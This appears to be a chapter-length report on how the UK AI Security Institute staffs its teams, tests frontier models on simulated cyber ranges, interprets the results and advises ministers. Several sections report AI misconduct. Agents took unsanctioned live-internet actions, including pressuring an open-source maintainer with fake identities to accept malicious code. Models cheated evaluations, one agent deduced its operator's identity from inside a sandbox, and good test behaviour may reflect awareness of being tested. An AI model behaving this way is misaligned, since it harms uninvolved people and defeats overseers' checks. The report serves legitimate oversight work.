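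Some jobs fall between researcher and official. The AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* on the researchers' pay scale, but didn't require applicants to be machine learning researchers. The manager would turn vague suggestions into research plans with milestones and recommend which projects to start or stop.

### Who does what

The workstream lead sets the research question. According to the AI Security Institute, the lead develops the team's strategy but has to make sure that its research answers "critical policy and operational questions". The lead also has to listen to experts and policymakers elsewhere in government, and reports to a deputy director. A lead who wanted to spend a year on a problem that no government decision depended on would presumably have to persuade the deputy director first.

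Senior researchers had a lot of freedom in practice, at least in the early days. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalled asking what he would work on if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone replied "What do you think?", so he went to the whiteboard and wrote a long list.

The AI Safety Institute's head of operations arranges computing power so that researchers don't have to. The advertisement for the post, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, also lists buildings, software approvals and the dealings with other departments that all three require. If a Chem-Bio project needs computers that can hold classified material, the programme manager works out the requirements with the government partners. The taskforce that preceded the institute got its first computing infrastructure by working with the prime minister's data science team, according to its first progress report.

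Delivery staff run many of the outside contracts. The red team's adviser would find suppliers, negotiate with them and manage the budget, while the heads of its research groups helped decide what to buy.

The approval a document needs depends on its type. For a research paper, the red team's adviser schedules the reviews and gets approval from senior staff and communications officials. A report on a company's model must be agreed by ministers and by senior civil servants across Whitehall (the central government departments). In its *AI Model Evaluations* advertisement, the AI Security Institute sought an official to coordinate the company and the institute's teams, then secure that agreement.

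The advertisement doesn't define "agreed". Ministers might only approve the timing of a report, or they might be able to change its wording, which would threaten the independence of the findings much more.

Delivery staff also handle much of the contact with other departments. The red team's adviser would receive requests from across government, decide which the team should take on, and present its work to people without technical training. In Chem-Bio, the programme manager works with Dstl, the UK Health Security Agency and the Ministry of Defence on shared data and joint research, but colleagues communicate the results.

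This saves the researchers time, but the person who explains a result may not have produced it. If a minister's adviser asks whether a newer model would do better, an official with no background in AI could easily give too confident an answer. The institute seems aware of the problem, since the Chem-Bio programme manager has to check that these colleagues' work is technically sound.

### A start-up in government

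UK AISI has described itself as a start-up in government since it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) used almost the same phrase in its first progress report, when it was building a research team nearly from nothing. According to the report, its parent department, DSIT, had about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher when the taskforce's chair arrived in June 2023. Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join in April.

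The AI Security Institute says it combines the authority of government with the expertise and agility of the private sector. In practice, this seems to mean hiring specialists quickly, giving them responsibility early, and releasing work before it is perfect. In an early progress report, the institute called government safety testing its first "product" and argued that government has to "ship fast and iterate" to keep pace with technology. The operations team builds internal tools in cycles of four to eight weeks, and its staff can stop projects that aren't working.

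The hiring process borrows from both Silicon Valley and the civil service. Applicants to be the cyber team's adviser had to write 250 words on an important truth that very few people agree with them on, a question made famous by the investor Peter Thiel. Applicants to be the red team's adviser had an interview on standard civil service behaviours, including "Delivering at Pace". The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says that its interviews for non-technical jobs follow civil service requirements but don't require answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which many departments expect.

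The institute has loosened some government rules and kept others:

| Area | What it does differently | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Hires people of almost any nationality for most technical jobs | Normal rules for non-technical jobs |
| Pay | Adds a large allowance to technical salaries | Civil service pay bands for officials |
| Appointments | Makes some temporary appointments without open competition | Oversight by the Civil Service Commission |
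| Interviews | Accepts answers in any format | Civil service interview requirements |
| Money | Tracks spending on its own live dashboards | An annual budget and Treasury processes |
| Conduct | No published exemption | The Civil Service Code |

The freedoms mostly help the institute hire researchers, who then work under many of the same rules as everyone else in government.

The institute is also much less independent than a real start-up. It can't raise money from investors or move into another business, and ministers can rename it or move it to another department, as they did in 2025 and 2026. On its first anniversary, in November 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote that the government planned to give it a basis in law, a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Two years later it still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

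### Where the two cultures clash

A former government AI lead said in Computing's article *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent* that too few technical people work in the civil service, so civil servants don't understand technologists. She was talking about government in general, and UK AISI has far more technical people than most public bodies. But its staff still have to buy things, write reports and get decisions from the rest of government.

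#### Buying things and getting software approved

People who have worked at AI companies may expect to install a new tool the same day, but in government that can require a security review, a budget code and a competition between suppliers. The institute wanted its head of operations to "personally unblock a stuck procurement" when necessary, which suggests that purchases get stuck. Its early progress report left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy" that the staff had overcome. Neither document names a purchase or gives the length of a delay, so it is hard to tell whether researchers typically wait days or months.

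The AI Security Institute says its security engineers build templates with safe settings already in place. A researcher who needs a cloud server for a risky model can start from an approved design with restricted internet access and automatic logging, and probably needs much less individual review.

Irving's view that friction with government has fallen may partly reflect his rank, because a senior leader probably gets things approved more easily than a new engineer does.

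#### Writing for different readers

Researchers write so that another expert can check their work. If a model completes an attack in 6 of 20 attempts, a careful researcher reports a success rate of 30% and adds that the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%. A minister is more likely to ask first whether to warn the electricity companies today.

The institute uses officials to close this gap. The testing team's advertisement listed "polished drafting" and "confident briefing" among the desirable skills, but required no experience of AI. The red team's adviser would turn results into memos, slides and short briefings. These job descriptions show that the institute expects researchers to need help with style, but they don't record any argument over a draft.

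#### Speaking in public

The Civil Service Code requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. It forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. The institute refers applicants to the code in advertisements for both technical jobs and officials' jobs. Agency staff and outside contractors aren't civil servants, so the institute presumably relies on their contracts to impose similar duties.

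Having to keep secrets is a big change for an academic used to posting results and opinions online, but probably a smaller one for someone from an AI company, where staff have to do the same.

Irving's writing gives some idea of what a senior researcher can say. In 2024, he wrote on the institute's own website that safety research was progressing too slowly and that market forces constantly pushed AI companies to put speed before caution. The code evidently didn't stop him from criticising the industry that the institute depends on for access. He was much less specific about the government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that a lot of the institute's influence on policy happened behind the scenes, and added "I assure you it is happening". Readers have to trust him on this, though he may well be right.

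#### Rank and expertise

Career officials normally get their authority from their grade, and researchers get theirs from knowing the subject. In the institute's teams, grade and expertise often give authority to different people. An official who runs a testing exercise might earn £44,195 while coordinating researchers who earn two or three times as much. That official can't settle a technical argument by seniority and probably lacks the expertise to settle it.

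The institute thinks delivery staff should earn influence by being useful. It wanted the Chem-Bio programme manager to rely on "competence and service, not authority or process", and the red team's adviser to win researchers' trust by making their lives easier. This should work well when researchers need a contract signed, but it seems less likely to work when an official has to tell them to stop a favourite project, because the programme manager can only recommend stopping it.

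Age differences can also complicate these working relationships. The AI Security Institute advertised for an experienced manager, as *Head of Strategy and Delivery*, to work with a deputy director and the red team's 25-year-old lead, Xander Davies. An official with 15 years in government could end up supporting someone who was at school when that official started. Davies has the technical knowledge to lead the team, but he will sometimes need the official to tell him which disagreements with other departments are worth pursuing.

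#### Tolerating uncertainty

Officials often have to decide on incomplete evidence, but they usually want some sign that a problem is real before they spend public money on it. For some AI risks, there is no such sign yet. Irving contrasted attempts to misuse a model, where companies agree on the threat and already have defences to test, with the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Experts disagree widely about whether and how that could happen. When the institute started research on controlling AI systems, no developer had protections in place, so its researchers had to simulate the defences before they could attack them.

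A sceptical official could reasonably ask why the government was testing imaginary defences against a danger that might never arrive. Irving would reply that both kinds of risk deserve work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced their own control measures. The best-known dispute of this kind happened in the United States, among people who were nearly all scientists.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano at NIST

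In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to the new US AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat attributed this to at least two unnamed people who it said had direct knowledge of the situation.

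NIST employees reportedly objected mainly to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, a related view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future. They feared that these ties could damage the institute's objectivity and integrity. Critics of effective altruism think it focuses too much on imagined catastrophes and too little on present harms such as biased AI systems.

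Staff also seem to have disliked the way he was hired. One source claimed that the department had rushed his appointment through without anyone knowing until that day, and the decision reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. NIST was already under pressure over the institute's transparency. In December 2023, members of Congress from both parties had complained that NIST hadn't announced a competition for planned research grants, one of which might have gone to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

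Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which President Biden's executive order required NIST to study. But Kaushik also understood why the staff were worried, because NIST had always done careful, well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose AI. This is the objection that matters most for mixed teams, because it concerns what counts as good science. However, it was Kaushik's explanation of how the staff might feel, and VentureBeat didn't attribute it to them.

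Much of the story was never confirmed. VentureBeat didn't say how many people objected or whether its sources worked at NIST. It had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but had received no replies when it published. The following month, Ars Technica still described the staff's opposition as a rumour and called VentureBeat's report controversial. I think some people at NIST were probably unhappy, but "revolt" is too strong a word for what the evidence shows.

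Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety in April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the other new leaders included an official from another part of the Commerce Department, one from the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor of political science.

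If VentureBeat's sources were right, the conflict was partly among researchers. NIST's measurement scientists doubted Christiano, who came from another field, and Raimondo, a political appointee, had chosen him without consulting them. She might have avoided some of the trouble by letting senior NIST scientists question him about his methods before she appointed him.

### What each group learns from the other

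Researchers at UK AISI learn how governments make decisions partly by helping to make them. Irving joined the British delegation at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a month after he started, and found it interesting and useful. He wrote that the diplomats, lawyers and policy officials he worked with impressed him, and that their disagreements were about strategy and details because they shared the same goals. This favourable account comes from a recruitment article, but he gave much the same impression when he announced his departure two years later.

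Rajkumar, a former PhD student, moved further into government work. By the time he left the civil service in August 2024, he had helped to create the institute, the Bletchley Park summit and a public computing programme. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) quotes Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, praising him as an "incredibly capable and dedicated civil servant".

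Officials learn about AI through daily work with researchers and some formal training. Delivery staff get five days a year for learning and development. The red team's head of delivery would in turn advise researchers on how to make their findings useful for policy. Every employee gets feedback from colleagues at several levels, and panels compare the ratings across teams. Researchers and officials in a mixed team presumably review each other, which gives both a reason to learn what the other's job involves.

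Some of this knowledge reaches the rest of government. A training course developed by two UK AISI colleagues has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, though the figure doesn't show how much participants learned or whether they used it. Outside the institute, academics at Imperial College London mentored civil servants on AI projects in a programme with 20 places. *From Theory to Practice*, the college's own account of its programme, describes the experience as equally valuable for the academics.

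Becoming fluent in another field can take years. Reich (2025), a political philosopher, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that he had spent seven or eight years mainly among AI people on Stanford's engineering campus. An official on a two-year posting to a research team has much less time.

Nate Burnikell, the institute's Chief Strategy Officer, is the clearest example of an official who stayed long enough to learn the science. He began his career as a civil service intern and rose to lead the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, doesn't cover how he learned the science, but he probably picked up much of it from the researchers he managed. They, in turn, had a manager who already knew how to get decisions made in Whitehall.

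## From a model test to a technical finding

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. To reach that finding, the institute had to get access to the model, choose a threat, design a task, estimate how long it would take people, run the model, check the results and write them up. It hasn't published who did which part, but how its teams usually divide work gives some idea.

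### Access and the choice of threat

Officials can negotiate access with a developer, but researchers have to tell them what to ask for. The public version of a chatbot refuses many requests for help with hacking, so a test of that version mostly measures its safeguards. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, UK AISI can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. This lets AISI measure what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

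The agreement also has to cover the right version of the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the institute later received a newer checkpoint, or version, of the same model. The newer one did better, although the public name hadn't changed.

Companies can differ in the access they give an institute at any one time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, in September 2026, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, Henry de Zoete told a parliamentary committee chair that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Researchers comparing the two companies' newest models would have had data on only one of them.

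The AI Security Institute can't test every model for every danger. In 2024 it wrote that it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Researchers know which abilities are improving quickly, and officials know which of those would change a government decision. For example, researchers would be interested if a model suddenly got better at chess, but no department would need a briefing about it.

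Cyber attack is an easy choice by both standards. The institute has tracked it since 2023, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can turn a finding into advice for companies.

### Building the task and timing people

UK AISI's first cyber tests asked chatbots questions. It then added capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

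Each of these challenges tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker may have to complete dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. Another, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, which is computers that control physical equipment.

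Cyber specialists know which mistakes real companies make and how an attacker would use them. Machine learning researchers know how to connect a model to the network as an agent, a system that uses software tools and works through many steps without further instructions. More is public about who built a later range, Zero Energy. The institute spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Delivery staff probably arranged the contract and the NCSC's time.

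The team also needs a human baseline, because a minister can't tell from "32 steps" how hard the attack is. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, but the real time could be quite different.

The institute has more reliable baselines for some of its shorter cyber tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Only six tasks were as long as eight hours, and the institute had few human timings for those.

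Researchers use these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. For example, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

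Errors in the baseline affect these two results differently. If experts needed only half the time the institute estimated for every task, every time horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were wrong, the doubling time would change too, because the newest models are the ones that complete those tasks.

The AI Security Institute has compared models with PhD holders or equivalent professionals on written questions in chemistry and biology. The experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model that beats those scores may still be worse than the experts at helping someone in a laboratory, so the institute also tests whether models can plan experiments and fix ones that go wrong.

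Officials can help choose a baseline by asking whom the model should be compared with. If ministers are worried about beginners with bad intentions, comparing the model with PhD holders does not address their concern.

### Running and checking the test

Researchers ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones ten times, limiting each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress as it approached the limit, so the institute expected it to do better with a higher one. A test result therefore depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

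The institute set a limit of only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter tasks, which understates what the models can do but makes old and new models comparable. Even so, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so these tasks can no longer measure how far its abilities extend.

The researchers then have to check how the model got its results. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For instance, a model might find the answer in a file someone forgot to delete, which doesn't show that it can break into a system. Researchers look for cheating in the transcripts, the records of what the model did, and have built software to search them.

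Neither of the two Mythos Preview reports describes how, or how thoroughly, the team checked the successful attempts for cheating. The Last Ones gives some protection because the team counts the steps along the way and would probably notice a model that jumped straight to the end.

An official without a technical background can ask useful questions at this stage, such as whether the model had help, whether the team left out any attempts, and whether anything broke. The researchers should have answers before a minister or journalist asks.

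### What three completions in ten can show

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model became twice as good in a month.

| Model | Completed attempts | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
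| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

UK AISI published the counts but not the intervals, which can be calculated from the counts with standard formulas. Each interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The April version completed three of ten attempts, so its interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. If its true rate were below that range, it would have less than a 2.5% chance of completing three or more attempts out of ten, and if its true rate were above the range, it would have less than a 2.5% chance of completing three or fewer.

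The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. Together, the versions had nine completions in 20 attempts, ten attempts each. If they were equally good, chance would split those nine completions at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time, according to a Fisher test. Researchers usually want that figure, the p-value, to be below 5% before they treat a difference as established.

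This doesn't show that the versions were equally good, because ten attempts with each would often miss a real improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, the team would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version.

Other evidence does suggest that the newer version was better. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In April the institute had been cautious about interpreting Mythos Preview's failure on that range, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers, which left its ability to attack the industrial ones largely untested.

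In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three of its ten attempts succeeded, with 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, which isn't far ahead of Opus 4.6. In most attempts, it seems to have got stuck about as early as Opus 4.6 did.

The first completion mattered even though the success rate was so uncertain. Before April, nobody had seen a model finish this attack, so some step might have been beyond all of them. One genuine completion rules that out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a lower bound, explaining that a completed task proves the ability is there, but that it is much less clear how well the ability carries over to other settings.

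A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can try again. If the true rate were 7%, the bottom of the April interval, ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. Real attackers may not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the company.

The result is less useful for comparing Mythos Preview with its competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted that sceptics had pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on several cyber tests and to the lack of a cyber catastrophe after its release. That is a fair objection to the most alarming claims about Mythos Preview, but a weaker one to the institute's finding, which concerned the model's performance in a test, not the likelihood of a catastrophe.

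### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones is easier than most attacks on a well-run company. Nobody is defending the network, it lacks security tools that many companies have, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

UK AISI included these limits in its main finding. It wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had network access. It added that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

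The institute's sentence works well because it states the model's ability together with the conditions under which it was shown. Shortening it to "the model can hack companies" would make the claim much more alarming than the test supports.

Adding defenders would make the tests more informative. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a research paper from April 2026, reports that attacking agents succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts across several fixed ranges. It proposes adding AI defenders that watch the network and respond during the attack. This would be more realistic, but the result would also depend on how good the defender was.

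Zero Energy was a step in that direction. It had stronger security than The Last Ones, including automated protection on its computers, and its builders didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. They expected it to last. But on 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

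Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100%, so chance is a much smaller problem than it was with Mythos Preview. The bigger problem is the test's design, because a mistake in the network's setup gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they still had no login details. More runs wouldn't correct for this, because every run started with the same extra access.

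The range also had no security team responding to the attack. It had no real users or cloud services, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

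Haigh nevertheless thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. That judgement combines the institute's test results with knowledge of real networks, which the researchers couldn't have got from the range.

### The August 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

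In August, the institute disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

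The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The agents had used the internet connection that the testers gave them, and hadn't broken out of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment that protects the institute's other systems.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Calculating a confidence interval as if the runs were independent would be a mistake, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. The institute wrote that it couldn't yet say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions, and wasn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

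Some of the causes were ordinary testing mistakes. In several runs, a badly configured prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. The institute also had no system for monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring detected it.

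These mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The institute partly agreed. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

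The institute had some warning that agents could do more than its staff expected. In April 2026, it had reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite measures meant to prevent this. That experiment was about what agents could learn and didn't involve attacks on outsiders, but it was a reason to recheck older assumptions.

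### The duties of a government tester

Developers agree to let UK AISI test their models, but the maintainer of the open-source project hadn't agreed to take part. A government tester therefore has a duty to people outside the test as well as to the companies and ministers who want its results. When a test is dangerous, researchers can explain how much realism it would lose without internet access, but a senior official who answers for the institute should decide whether the public has to bear the risk.

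The institute now requires researchers to justify internet access, monitors runs as they happen, and designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. It also said it would check that tasks can be solved in the intended way. These changes are sensible, and the first two would probably have prevented the incident or ended it much sooner.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, after several of its teams had worked on security with support from the NCSC. During a pause like this, developers may keep releasing models while the government knows less about them.

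A tester also has to tell people what went wrong. UK AISI contacted GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and other affected parties. It publicly described its mistakes and the models' behaviour, and began auditing its earlier tests for similar cases. It also said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review. Outside review is especially valuable here because the institute would otherwise be investigating itself while asking companies to accept scrutiny from others.

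Safer tests can be less realistic. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models couldn't attack outsiders, but they also couldn't look up information or download tools as a real attacker would. In another evaluation, published in September, it studied unsanctioned attacks entirely in simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models.

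A simulation can also mislead testers if the model recognises it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October, the institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations were better training and the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness is the reason, good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

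## From a technical finding to advice for ministers

A minister who hears that a model completed a simulated attack in three out of ten attempts still doesn't know what to do. Someone has to work out who is in danger, how soon, and what the government could do. In Britain, officials do most of this work, and they have to fit the answer into a briefing that a minister can read in ten minutes.

### How advice reaches a minister

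Officials usually give formal advice in a submission, a paper of a few pages about a single decision. The official who drafts it puts the recommendation and the deadline at the top, then explains the background, the realistic options and what each would cost. The submission also covers legal risks and the likely public reaction, because the minister will have to defend the decision.

Senior officials have to clear the paper first, and lawyers, finance staff and press officers usually check the parts that concern them. It then goes to the minister's private office, a small team that manages the minister's papers and diary. The minister agrees, refuses or asks questions, and a private secretary sends the answer in writing. In an emergency this can happen within hours, often through a meeting or a phone call.

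Decisions that affect several departments need wider agreement. The minister in charge normally writes to the members of a Cabinet committee, a group of senior ministers who can decide for the whole government. Outsiders rarely see these letters. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he hadn't sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

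The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets departments withhold information about how they make policy, unless the public interest favours releasing it. The usual justification is that officials are franker when they don't expect their advice to be published. Officials who give evidence to Parliament speak on behalf of their ministers and don't normally reveal what they advised. UK AISI's submissions therefore stay private, so people outside government can't tell how often ministers follow them.

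### What a test result gains and loses

The April 2026 finding on Mythos Preview shows how much officials have to add to turn a technical result into advice for ministers. UK AISI found that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had access. Organisations with such networks were the likely victims, but most criminals couldn't use the model because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. The more urgent danger was that criminals would soon get a similar model.

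How soon criminals could get a comparable model depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The AI Security Institute later found that the best of these matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap held for Mythos Preview, criminals could have had a comparable model between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough, because Mythos Preview was a large advance on earlier models and open-weight developers may have needed longer to match it.

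A submission also has to tell the minister what can be done. The researchers know which steps of the attack the model completed easily, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) knows which defences ordinary companies lack. Together they could, for example, advise companies to install security updates within days instead of weeks. Ministers could leave this to the NCSC's routine guidance, write to companies themselves, or make minimum standards compulsory. Compulsory standards would probably achieve the most, but passing a law could take a year or more.

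Each person who shortens the finding can drop something important. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, the institute had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. By April, according to Quinn, ministers were telling businesses that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months.

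Ministers may have had newer data than the February estimate of 4.7 months, but doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year rather than an almost sixfold one. "Capabilities" is also much vaguer than the length of a task, so a business leader could easily conclude that the danger to their company doubles every four months, which the institute hadn't measured.

### The institute's channels

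The formal route to ministers is through the parent department, now the Cabinet Office. Narayan is the responsible minister there, and LBC reported in September that Burnham had given him a seat at the Cabinet table.

Findings could also reach ministers through Jade Leung while she was the prime minister's AI adviser. Two months after she gave up that post, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister themselves.

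Cyber findings also go to the NCSC, which can publish guidance under its own name without waiting for ministers to announce a policy. Information also comes back from the NCSC, which receives reports from victims of attacks. These reports help officials judge whether a danger found in testing has reached real companies, since the institute's tests can't measure how often criminals use AI.

Other departments need different parts of the same result. If a model becomes better at impersonating people, the Home Office will want to know how this affects fraud, and the Treasury how it affects banks. The Ministry of Defence may care only whether it helps a hostile state. The institute's delivery staff decide which requests to take on, so they have some influence over which departments hear about a risk early.

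Allied governments are another audience. The AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June. Countries without their own testers can learn a lot this way, but the institute's agreements with developers presumably limit what it can pass on.

Parliament mostly hears from the institute through ministers. When Kyle renamed it in 2025, he promised to keep both Houses updated on its work. Members of Parliament also ask their own questions. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a committee chair asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament in September 2026, whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules existed for reporting such incidents.

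### After the Mythos Preview findings

The institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express.

Two days later, on 15 April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis responded publicly in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), telling business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. The UK government's web version, *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, refers to an OpenAI announcement made "last night", so officials must have been editing the letter within a day of its release, which is very fast for a letter from two ministers.

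The advice was less new. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber security at the top of the organisation, according to Cyber Exchange's *AI cyber threats* (2026). They referred larger businesses to an existing code of practice and smaller ones to the NCSC's tools. In a letter to the Financial Times at the same time, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations to raise their basic standards, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

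The warning also reached the financial sector. Ritchie wrote in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the Chancellor had told banks to brace for a major security event after Mythos. Ritchie mentioned this in passing while arguing for regulation, so it is weaker evidence than the ministers' own letter.

None of these steps forced a company to do anything. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was going through Parliament at the time, but ministers had introduced it in November 2025, months before the institute tested Mythos Preview. The findings seem to have changed how urgently ministers spoke about cyber security more than what they required of companies. It isn't clear how many businesses changed their defences as a result.

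### The letter of November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI systems that help build their successors. He read parts of it to Parliament's Liaison Committee the next day. The committee, made up of the MPs who chair other committees, questions the prime minister on any subject.

The directors' main judgement was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They believed this could happen on the current course, but said they were "highly uncertain". According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, they were also "highly uncertain" about how far AI companies would get in using AI to build new models. One possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable one without human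 involvement, and that system then develops another.

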